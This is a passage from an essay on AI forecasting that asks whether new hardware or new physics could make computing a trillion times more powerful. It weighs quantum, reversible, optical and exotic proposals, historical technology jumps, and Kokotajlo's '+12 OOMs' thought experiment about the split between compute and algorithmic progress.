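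Babbush and colleagues also calculated when a quadratic speedup like Grover's would make a quantum computer faster than an ordinary one. If a test takes time *q* on the quantum computer and *c* on the ordinary one, the quantum computer is faster only on problems that take it longer than *q*²/*c*. For a very simple test, with *q* at 17 milliseconds and *c* at 33 nanoseconds, this threshold is 2.4 hours against one ordinary processor and about a year against 3,000. Algorithms with larger speedups have better prospects, since an exponential advantage soon makes up for slow gates.

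Error correction takes many qubits too. At the level of protection Babbush and colleagues assume, each reliable qubit needs around 1,800 physical ones, so even a search using 100 reliable qubits would need about 180,000. Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits. Experiments on it showed in 2024 that a larger error-correcting code can reduce errors as the theory predicts.

### Could new kinds of hardware help train AI?

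AI training consists mainly of multiplying huge tables of numbers and moving the results around. Quantum computers are badly suited to this. Babbush and colleagues note that in machine learning, researchers have rigorously shown large quantum speedups only for contrived problems, though they have shown smaller speedups, often quadratic, for a wider range of problems. A quantum computer might still help indirectly, for example by simulating new materials for chips.

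Reversible chips suit AI better than general-purpose computing because they could do AI's repetitive arithmetic. Thornton thinks adiabatic logic is unlikely to suit general-purpose processors, but might do the arithmetic in specialised chips while conventional circuits control it. The London company Vaire has built a test chip called Ice River, which uses simple reversible circuits. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that its power supply is on the chip, and TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports that it cut power use by about 30%.

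That saving is close to the result for Ice River's adder circuit. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the adder, which would mean about 29% less energy, and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and that its second chip would aim for competitive performance. Ice River is good evidence that energy recovery works on a real chip. But ordinary chips, at their usual rate of doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, would match a 30% saving in about 17 months.

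Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that ordinary chips have to suppress. Their circuits settle into random states with probabilities the user can set, so they could be useful for AI methods that rely on random samples, such as some image generators. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, presents Normal Computing's CN101 chip. ARIA is backing such work because AI needs so much energy, but a first chip isn't enough to tell how well the approach would work for training large models.

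Optical hardware may help sooner, mainly by reducing the energy needed to move data. Sending one bit between chips electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, more than an H100 uses for a 16-bit FLOP. Light can carry signals over long distances with little loss. Optical processors can also multiply numbers as light passes through them, but storing the results usually requires converting them back into electrical signals, which uses some of the energy saved.

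Even if reversible or optical designs eventually added a 100-fold gain to the 200-fold available from transistors, computers would do only about 20,000 times as much computation per joule as they do today. A trillionfold gain would require a further factor of 50 million.

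## Could new physics bring a sudden leap in computing power?

A trillionfold gain within a few decades would require either accelerating progress or an undiscovered physical effect.

### Has progress in computing been speeding up?

Computing power grows exponentially if its doubling time stays constant, and super-exponentially if the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the second takes 1.8 years and the third 1.62. The table shows how long growth would take with and without this shrinkage.

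| Doubling time | 1,000-fold | Millionfold | Trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| 10% shorter each time | 13 years | 17.6 years | 19.7 years |

The second curve reaches infinity after 20 years, so a real trend that followed it would have to break down before then. Other super-exponential curves speed up more gently and never reach infinity.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and about every year by 2001. He attributed this acceleration to engineers using better computers to design the next ones, and to growing spending on computing.

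On this curve, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. An H100 bought that year for $30,000 provided about 6.6 × 10¹³ operations per second for each $1,000, which is 300 times less. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected them to reach the brain figure by 2010, and they did around 2012.

The doubling time did not keep shrinking either. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that computing power per dollar, which had grown tenfold about every 4 years for a quarter of a century, was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of about 2.5 years for graphics chips. For AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025, it found 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies about 11 months. These figures cover different kinds of chip, but they look more like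 alternating fast and slow periods than steady acceleration. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* also found a slow period in the 1970s and 1980s.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea more carefully. They used six measures of the performance and cost of storing, sending and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant doubling time for all six, but two exponential periods with a single change of pace fitted the data at least as well as continuous acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus had already suggested such a change around the Second World War. One past change gives little reason to expect another, and Nagy and colleagues also warned that curves fitted to past data may predict the future badly.

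The most extreme claim is Neven's law, named after Hartmut Neven of Google. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* (2019) explains that it combines two exponential trends. Simulating *n* qubits on an ordinary computer can take about 2ⁿ units of work, and Google's quantum chips were improving exponentially. If a chip started with four qubits and the number doubled every year, the work of simulating it would grow from 16 units to more than 4 billion in three years. In December 2018, a laptop could reproduce a calculation by Google's best chip, but by February 2019 the researchers needed Google's server network.

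Neven expected a quantum computer to outperform every ordinary one in 2019, and Google announced such a result that October, using 53 qubits. Its Willow chip had 105 qubits in 2024, so the number took five years to double, whereas yearly doubling would have given about 1,700. Google had estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the 2019 calculation, but other researchers later found a method that took about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. The quantum computing researcher Andrew Childs had doubted Neven's law partly because ordinary algorithms keep improving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quanta of Solace*, was reluctant to fit any curve to qubit counts that had not yet gone much above 50.

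### Which problems could new physics make easy?

A new physical effect could help far more than faster chips if it let a computer skip most of the work in a search. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the problem's size. A problem of size 100 takes about a million steps if the work grows with the cube of the size, but about 10³⁰ if it doubles with each unit of size. Cubic growth is polynomial, which counts as efficient.

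| Class | What it contains | Physics that might solve it efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as sorting a list | None needed |
| NP | Problems whose answers are easy to check, such as giant Sudoku puzzles | Nonlinear quantum mechanics |
| PP | Deciding whether more than half of all candidates pass a test | Postselection |
| PSPACE | Problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take | Closed timelike curves |
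| Uncomputable problems | For example, deciding whether any given program will ever stop | Spacetimes that allow infinite computation |

The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient method for one would work for all of them. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists for ordinary computers. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas, June 2026) described the question as open. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (October 2026) still treats the difficulty of these problems as expected but unproven. Most experts think that even quantum computers can't solve them efficiently. If those experts are wrong, a leap might come from software alone.

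Finding a program of a given length that passes a test is also an NP problem, if the test runs quickly. A machine that solved NP-complete problems could therefore find programs far longer than the few hundred bits that blind search could reach, but someone would still have to write a good test.

### Nonlinear quantum mechanics

Standard quantum mechanics is linear, so each part of a superposition changes as it would if the other parts were absent. The part containing the right answer to a search therefore can't affect the rest, which is why Grover's algorithm offers only a modest speedup. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg described a version of the theory with small nonlinear terms that experimenters could look for.

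Abrams and Lloyd (1998), in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, showed how a computer could use such terms:

1. The computer tests all 2ⁿ candidate answers in superposition and puts the result into one qubit. If no answer passes, the qubit is exactly 0. If one passes, it differs from 0 by about one part in 2ⁿ.
2. Ordinary quantum operations can't widen that gap, but a nonlinear operation can.
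3. The computer turns the qubit to a position where the operation widens the gap, applies it, and repeats until a measurement can tell the two cases apart.

With 100-bit answers, the gap starts at about one part in 10³⁰. If each repetition doubled the gap, about 100 repetitions would be enough, and even a 1% increase each time would require only about 7,000. Grover's algorithm would need about 10¹⁵ tests. The computer could find the answer itself by repeating the procedure for one bit at a time. Abrams and Lloyd also showed how to count the answers that pass, which is probably harder than finding one.

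They argued that their method did not need exponentially precise operations, but Aaronson was not convinced in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. The process that magnifies a tiny signal might also magnify tiny errors, and the usual theorems about quantum error correction no longer apply. He left open whether some particular nonlinear operation could avoid this problem.

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that most nonlinear theories also conflict with relativity, because they would allow messages faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob have a pair of entangled particles and Alice measures hers in one of two ways. Her choice affects which states Bob's particle might be in, but in the linear theory Bob sees the same statistics either way. A nonlinear operation could make the statistics differ, so Bob would learn Alice's choice immediately, however far away she was.

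Experiments have found no nonlinearity in quantum mechanics so far. In 1989 American physicists checked whether the frequency of a beryllium ion in superposition depended on the balance between its two states. They found that nonlinear effects could account for at most 4 parts in 10²⁷ of the nucleus's binding energy per particle. More recently, theorists proposed a nonlinear theory that doesn't allow faster-than-light messages. To test it, a team switched a voltage on or left it off depending on the results of quantum measurements, then looked for traces of the voltage when it was off. They found none, with a sensitivity of about 5 parts in 10¹¹.

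A very small effect might still exist but could be too weak to help. If each repetition widened the gap by one part in 10²⁰, a 100-bit search would take about 7 × 10²¹ repetitions, far more than Grover's algorithm needs.

Gravity is one possible source of nonlinearity. Physicists don't know whether gravity follows quantum rules. If it doesn't, and responds only to the average position of matter, each half of a heavy particle in superposition would attract the other half. Fox and colleagues show that this would make the particle's behaviour nonlinear, and that a computer could in principle use this nonlinearity to solve NP-complete problems. In one version of the calculation, the effect grows with the square of the particle's mass, but experimenters have created such superpositions only with very light objects. Other theories of non-quantum gravity, such as Jonathan Oppenheim's, add randomness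 in a way that keeps the evolution linear on average, so the argument does not apply to them.

### Time loops and postselection

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back to its own past. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain such paths, but nobody knows whether they can exist. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed a rule to prevent paradoxes, which requires whatever comes out in the past to match whatever later goes into the loop.

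A computer could use this rule to open a combination lock. It receives a code from the future and tries it. If the code works, the computer sends the same code back in time, and if not, it sends back the next one. The only consistent history is one in which the computer receives a working code, so it never has to search.

Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2008 that computers with such loops, whether ordinary or quantum, could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The computer would send its whole memory around the loop, advancing the calculation by one step each time. For the loop to be consistent, it must contain the result of the full calculation, even one that would normally take longer than the age of the universe. This would require a stable time loop that engineers could send data through. Deutsch's rule would also have to be correct, and physicists have proposed alternatives.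 Under one by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, time loops act like postselection and could efficiently solve only the problems in PP.

Postselection means keeping only the runs of a computation that end in a chosen way, without having to perform the rest. In practice, researchers can discard unwanted runs, but they still have to wait for a good one. Aaronson proved in 2004 that a quantum computer with this ability to postselect without waiting could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PP.

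Aaronson calls one version "anthropic computing". The machine guesses an answer at random and destroys the world if it is wrong. If every quantum outcome happens in some branch of reality, as some physicists believe, surviving observers should find a correct answer. The scheme is morally objectionable, and it would also need an almost perfectly reliable machine. A random 100-bit guess is right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and any real device would break down far more often than that, so nearly all survivors would find a broken machine and a wrong answer.

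### Infinite computation in a finite time

The most ambitious proposals rely on relativity. Someone could leave a computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light and come home to the answer. If a trillion years passed on Earth during one year on the ship, the Sun would die long before the computer finished. The trip would also require about 9 × 10²⁸ joules for each kilogram of the ship, which is the Sun's entire output for four minutes.

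In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, an observer could receive signals from a computer's entire infinite future within a finite time. The computer could run a program and send a signal if the program ever stopped. If no signal came, the observer would know that the program never stops. Working this out for every program is hypercomputation, which no ordinary computer can do. The computer would have to run forever without breaking down or running out of energy. The idealised interior of a rotating black hole has the right geometry, but the interiors of real ones are probably unstable, and the observer could not bring the answer back out.

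Aaronson objects that such proposals ignore quantum mechanics. Many physicists think times shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, have no meaning. If the first step of a computation took half a second and each later step took half as long as the one before, the machine would reach that limit in fewer than 150 steps. Computers that calculate with infinitely precise numbers have a similar problem, because physics seems to allow only a finite amount of information in any region.

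The philosopher Mark Hogarth replies, through a character in a dialogue, that the standard theoretical computer could not exist in our universe either, since it needs unlimited time. Aaronson answers that theorems about ordinary computers also have consequences for finite ones. For example, one simple problem in logic provably requires a circuit with at least 10¹²⁵ gates for inputs of size 610. Nobody has derived comparable practical conclusions from hypercomputers.

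### Is the difficulty of these problems a law of nature?

Aaronson suggests that physicists might one day treat the difficulty of NP-complete problems like the second law of thermodynamics, and be suspicious of any proposed theory that made these problems easy. The evidence is that many clever shortcuts fail once someone counts all the energy, time and precision they need.

Soap bubbles are a simple example. According to computer science folklore, if you dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film will form the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is NP-complete in one form of the problem. Aaronson tried the experiment. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more pegs it did so less often, and sometimes it didn't connect them all. A film can settle into a network that is shorter than similar ones but not the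 shortest overall, as a rock can rest in a mountain crevice without rolling to the bottom.

This argument is weaker because physicists have been surprised before by what computers can do. In 1990 many experts would have said that no machine could factor large numbers efficiently, but in 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do it. If those experts had treated the difficulty of factoring as a law of nature, they would have wrongly counted it as evidence against quantum mechanics. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had shown factoring to be NP-complete, and factoring has an unusually regular structure. Still, nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

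Fox and colleagues take the computing power of non-quantum gravity as evidence that gravity is quantum. Adrian Kent draws the opposite conclusion from similar physics, emphasising that experimenters might find and use that power. *Unconventional Quantum Computing Devices* offers the sensible compromise that the computational consequences count against nonlinear theories, but only experiments can settle whether those theories are true.

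### How often does technology jump?

History gives another way to estimate the odds. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events were clear jumps of more than 100 years' progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the average rate of such jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

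Two of the ten involved new physics:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump of some 7,000 years.
- **High-temperature superconductors.** Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when cold. Physicists had understood the standard theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years, and further records followed quickly.

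The chance of a sudden trillionfold jump in computing power within 20 years seems to be well below 1%. Such a jump would equal about a century of progress at one doubling every 2.5 years. If jumps of a century's progress had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance over 20 years would be 2%. That is probably much too high for computing, because most of the trends with big jumps had been moving slowly, so a century of progress was a small multiple. Nuclear weapons had by far the largest multiple of the ten, at about 2,250, and even three such jumps in a row would fall short of a trillion by a factor of nearly 90. Particle accelerators, telecommunications and computer chess all improved enormously without any large jump.

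Even a real jump in performance can be less useful than it sounds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable greatly sped up short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. A new kind of computer could likewise be very fast at one task but useless or too expensive for training AI.

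It also takes time to turn a discovery into a machine. The first nuclear weapons were built less than seven years after the discovery of fission, by a wartime project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI companies could easily spend that much if they believed in a new effect. Other technologies have taken far longer. More than 30 years after Shor's discovery, nobody has a quantum computer that can factor the large numbers used in cryptography, and high-temperature superconductors still have mostly specialised uses after nearly 40 years.

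### Would AI-assisted physics change the odds?

AI systems could shorten some of these delays. They are already very strong at mathematics, so they may find consequences of existing theories that physicists have missed, and they could help design experiments and search for new materials. If AI made jumps ten times as frequent, the 0.1% rate would become 1% a year, or about an 18% chance over 20 years. But the same discount for the size of the jump would apply, and much of the extra research would probably speed up ordinary progress rather than produce jumps.

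AI can't make a physical effect exist. If quantum mechanics is exactly linear and time loops are impossible, better research will only confirm this sooner. Experiments on gravity and heavy superpositions also need equipment that takes years to build. AI is therefore more likely to speed up the development of a useful effect than to make its discovery probable. If the discovery depended on AI systems already better than the best human physicists, it would come too late to be an independent route to superintelligence.

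## What could be built if computers became a trillion times faster?

A trillionfold increase in computing power is very unlikely, but imagining one helps to separate what computing power can do from what requires new ideas. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) supposed that every computer became a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and that ideas about AI then developed as they really did until the end of 2020. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 that year with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In the thought experiment, a developer could use 10³⁵ FLOP, which would take all of today's AI chips about 32,000 years to perform.

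Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, asked what people could build with that much computation and how likely it was that some of what they built would be transformative.

### Kokotajlo's five projects

The first project, OmegaStar, is a giant version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee. OmegaStar would have ten million times as many parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain, and would train on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store. It would switch between games to avoid forgetting earlier ones, and might learn skills that work in many of them. Kokotajlo would also train it to predict text, images and video.

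Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video. People would write a library of small functions for it, such as splitting a vague question into parts or checking a claim with a search engine. They would chain these functions into what Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy, which could pursue a goal over a long period. Simulated evolution would then improve the bureaucracies.

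In Crystal Nights, intelligence evolves in a planet-sized virtual world. Even 10³⁵ FLOP is a millionth of Cotra's estimate for natural evolution, so Kokotajlo proposed shortcuts. The animals could grow large brains without penalty and pass on some of their learning to their offspring, and monoliths would give food to any animal that solved a reasoning puzzle. Starting with large-brained land animals would also help. By my arithmetic, simulating the brains for only the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, 20 times the FLOP available.

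Skunkworks would use the extra computing power for engineering. In the 2000s, an evolutionary program designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft by simulating each design and modifying the best. A pair of these antennas was 93% efficient, while a pair of the contractor's conventional antennas was 38% efficient. Kokotajlo imagined the same method with simulations a million times more detailed, testing 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations.

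In Neuromorph, the builders would start from a scan of a human brain but wouldn't try to emulate that brain. They would fill in whatever the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details, run the result for a simulated year, and search for variations that learned something useful.

| Project | Main calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 30,000 games × 10³⁰ FLOP per game | 3 × 10³⁴ |
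| Amp(GPT-7), training | 6 × 10¹⁷ parameters × 10¹⁷ pieces of data | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| Amp(GPT-7), evolution | 50,000 generations × 50,000 bureaucracies × 10⁸ steps × 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10³⁵ |
| Crystal Nights | Cotra's 10⁴¹, reduced a millionfold | 10³⁵ |
| Skunkworks | A present-day simulation × 10⁶ for detail × 10⁶ designs | 10¹² times the original |
| Neuromorph | 100,000 generations × 100,000 brains × 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated year | 10³⁵ |

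These are rough figures. One commenter noticed that running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), not the six needed in training. That would cut the computation needed to evolve the bureaucracies by two-thirds. But Kokotajlo also assumed that each step produces a single token, and steps of several hundred tokens would take far more computation than the scenario allows.

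### From 10³⁵ FLOP to a date

Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%. He would have said 99%, but he allowed for unknown problems and other people's disagreement.

This matters for forecasts because Cotra's model depends on the answer to almost the same question. Its median for the computation needed with the ideas of 2020 is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which in effect gives a 50% chance that this much would be enough. Someone who prefers 80% and scales up Cotra's probabilities below 10³⁵ in proportion would put 48% where Cotra put the lowest 30%. Their median would therefore fall near Cotra's 30% mark, which came a little after 2040. Cotra's own median came a little after 2050, so theirs would be about ten years earlier.

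Most readers who answered Kokotajlo's poll agreed with the high figure, but they probably already found the scenario interesting. Joseph Carlsmith gave 65% for twelve extra orders of magnitude and 25% for six. After more discussion, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to about 80%, partly because larger models might stop improving for some unknown reason. He also thought AI might have to practise very long tasks before it could do them, in which case even 10³⁵ FLOP would not be enough to train it.

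### What would the computation produce?

One reviewer of the post liked the question but not the answers, because the five examples describe what goes into each project but leave readers to assume that the results would be impressive. The Skunkworks example amounts to the claim that more computation would be useful for engineering simulations. Amp(GPT-7) evolves for 50,000 generations, but the post doesn't explain why that would be enough. Researchers could have used GPT-3's training budget to evolve GPT-3 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, but nobody had thought it worth doing.

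I think this criticism is largely right. When the Darwin Gödel Machine later ran a small search of this kind, it gained less than one ordinary model upgrade did. Kokotajlo replied that the post was already long, and that he had been reluctant to argue in public that particular designs for powerful AI would work. He mainly wanted to identify the disagreement that most affected people's forecasts.

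The AI researcher Rohin Shah had a more specific objection to Neuromorph. He asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm if such a search could find a working human-sized brain. A worm has 302 neurons, and simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost around $3. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah replied that even if worms were 100 times harder, the search would cost only $300. He expected the main difficulty to be the many unspecified details, such as how to connect the neurons to the senses.

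Kokotajlo thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to work, but still gave it a better than even chance. A former neuroscientist in the discussion was 95% confident that the Blue Brain Project's model would become generally intelligent if scaled up with a trillion times more computing power. I find that far too high, since simulations of much smaller brains with known wiring still don't behave like the originals.

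A commenter who worked in aerospace pointed out that engineering simulations are often limited by missing measurements. For example, engineers don't have enough good data on how liquid fuel sloshes in weightlessness, and a simulation with the wrong assumptions gives wrong answers no matter how finely it divides the fuel. Simulating every molecule would avoid some of those assumptions, but it would take far more computing power and might have similar problems. Gathering the data could easily take longer than the few years in the scenario.

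Kokotajlo mostly accepted this for Skunkworks, but not for Crystal Nights, where the simulated world could have any laws of physics that encouraged intelligence. That distinction seems fair, but nobody has yet found such laws, and the artificial worlds built so far have stopped producing anything new.

### How much of the trillion did AI turn out to need?

A leading model of 2026 uses about 10²⁶ FLOP in training, around 300 times as much as GPT-3. That increase covers 2.5 of the 12 orders of magnitude in a trillionfold speedup, and better methods have made up for much of the rest. If better methods reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three to six each year, the combined gain from methods and added computation since 2020 is about 5.4 to 7.2 orders of magnitude. Training today's models with the methods of 2020 would then have taken between about 10²⁹ and 5 ×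 10³⁰ FLOP.

This supports Kokotajlo's view that 10³⁵ FLOP was a generous budget. Today's models haven't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they do a good deal of expert work, and half of the twelve orders of magnitude are still unused. The comparison assumes that the old methods would have kept improving with scale and that developers could have found enough data. No one has tested either assumption at 10³⁰ FLOP.

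Amp(GPT-7) came closest to what developers went on to build. Language models now break tasks into parts, use search engines and other software, and work in teams, with far fewer than 10¹⁷ parameters. Developers trained them directly to use tools and reason step by step, rather than evolving billions of bureaucracies.

The company Magic has come close to running the thought experiment in reverse, combining the ideas of 2026 with the computation of 2020. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model. Training it cost about $0.5 million and took about half the computation used for GPT-3, or about a fiftieth of that used for DeepSeek's model. The company compared how well the models predict private code, research papers and mathematical reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence of how well its model would do a job.

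### The shares of computing power and algorithms

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks (2020)* concluded that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and that neither is negligible. If chips and algorithms each become ten times better, a developer can do what used to take 100 times the computation. Anyone dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms therefore has to add the logarithms of their gains.

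Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then fitted this equation:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the model's capability and *F* the FLOP used to train it. The number *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

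The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year. Better algorithms and data account for about 0.30 of that, which leaves 0.25 for extra computation. By the same equation, a gain of 0.25 requires about 4.5 times as much computation each year, which matches the four- to fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute at the time. Algorithms therefore contributed only slightly more than computation. But the three families of Meta models gave very different values of *k*, so the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, and the share due to algorithms could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

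The equation also gives a rough answer to Kokotajlo's question. A trillionfold increase in computation would add 0.168 × ln 10¹², or about 4.6, to a model's capability. That is more than four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about eight years of progress at the frontier. With the highest and lowest values of *k*, it equals six to ten years. This extrapolates far beyond the data, so I'd treat it as a sign that the effect would be very large rather than a forecast.

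Newer evidence suggests that algorithms account for a larger share of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models having used more.

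Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference in scores came from the later stage, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

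*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting code they have not seen before. Since early 2026, that error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of the models' overall capability have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### Why the two are hard to separate

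Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take computing power. Kaplan still ranks computing power among the most important resources for AI research, and his company, Anthropic, spends accordingly. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

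Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, ten times the computing power would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and a trillion times the computing power would make it about 250,000 times as fast. The second figure is not believable, because researchers would run out of ideas to test long before they used such a machine fully. As Tadepalli says, computing power is useless without experiments worth running.

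Many algorithmic improvements also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If researchers discover the technique on small computers and measure it later on larger ones, they will credit the algorithm with a gain that also required the larger hardware.

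Davidson thinks the resulting error is small when companies compare models only a year apart. In another invented example, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches what the old algorithms would have achieved with 10²⁶, a gain of 3.3 times. At the old model's 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain from the new algorithms is 2.5 times. The error could be much larger over several years, as training runs grow a thousandfold. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains were the same at every scale because they didn't have enough data to check.

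Patel and Han (2026) provide some of that evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling each year. A sixfold yearly gain would be about 47,000-fold over six years.

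Scale probably explains part of that difference. However, Patel and Han used only public methods, left out reinforcement learning and tested the models on fairly easy questions. They also argue that the main achievement of model research was making very large training runs possible. As networks grow, the numbers that guide training can become extremely large or shrink to almost nothing, and memory and communication can become too slow.

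The thought experiment removes the limits on memory and communication, but a developer in 2020 would still have had to keep a model with 10¹⁷ parameters stable during training. The first attempts would probably have failed. Since each attempt would have taken little time, the developer could have tried thousands of fixes. The developer would soon have moved beyond the ideas of 2020, and might have discovered many of the next five years' improvements in a few months.

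### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already far more powerful than the best software needs, so new software can immediately run very fast or in many copies. Brain emulation would benefit from an overhang if it were developed late.

Every trained model also creates an overhang, though a smaller one, because training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. If a developer trained Kokotajlo's GPT-7 in 100 days, the same computers could then run about 3.5 billion copies of it, each producing ten tokens a second.

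A sudden leap in hardware would immediately give all existing software a surplus of computing power, known as an overhang. If today's AI chips became a trillion times faster, they could together perform 10³⁵ FLOP every second. At that speed, simulating the whole of evolution would take 12 days by Cotra's estimate of the computation required, but a billion years by Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate. Blind search would still be hopeless, and brain emulation would still lack the biological data it needs.

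Among the brute-force methods, simulated evolution would benefit most, but I expect ordinary AI would benefit first. Developers already have working programs for training models and could start larger runs as soon as the new machines were installed. Anyone replaying evolution would have to design a simulated world in which intelligence is useful, then find out whether it evolved there. They would probably ask the improved models to help with the design, and by then those models might already be better at most intellectual work than anything likely to evolve in the simulation.

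David Krueger suggested in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that people should use the extra computation to search for better network designs and learning algorithms, which is close to Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. That would be a good use of the machines, but today's language models would guide the search, so this too would be faster software progress more than a separate route.

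### Running out of data and tests

Data would be the first serious obstacle for a developer with a trillion times more computing power. GPT-7 needs 10¹⁷ tokens, hundreds of times more than the hundreds of trillions Patel and Han mention for today's large models. To spend 10³⁵ FLOP on a single pass through 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the developer would need a model with 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters, or about 200,000 for every synapse in a human brain. The developer could also use up computation by repeating the data dozens of times, but Patel and Han cite evidence that repeating a small, carefully chosen dataset this often works less well than using a larger one of lower quality.

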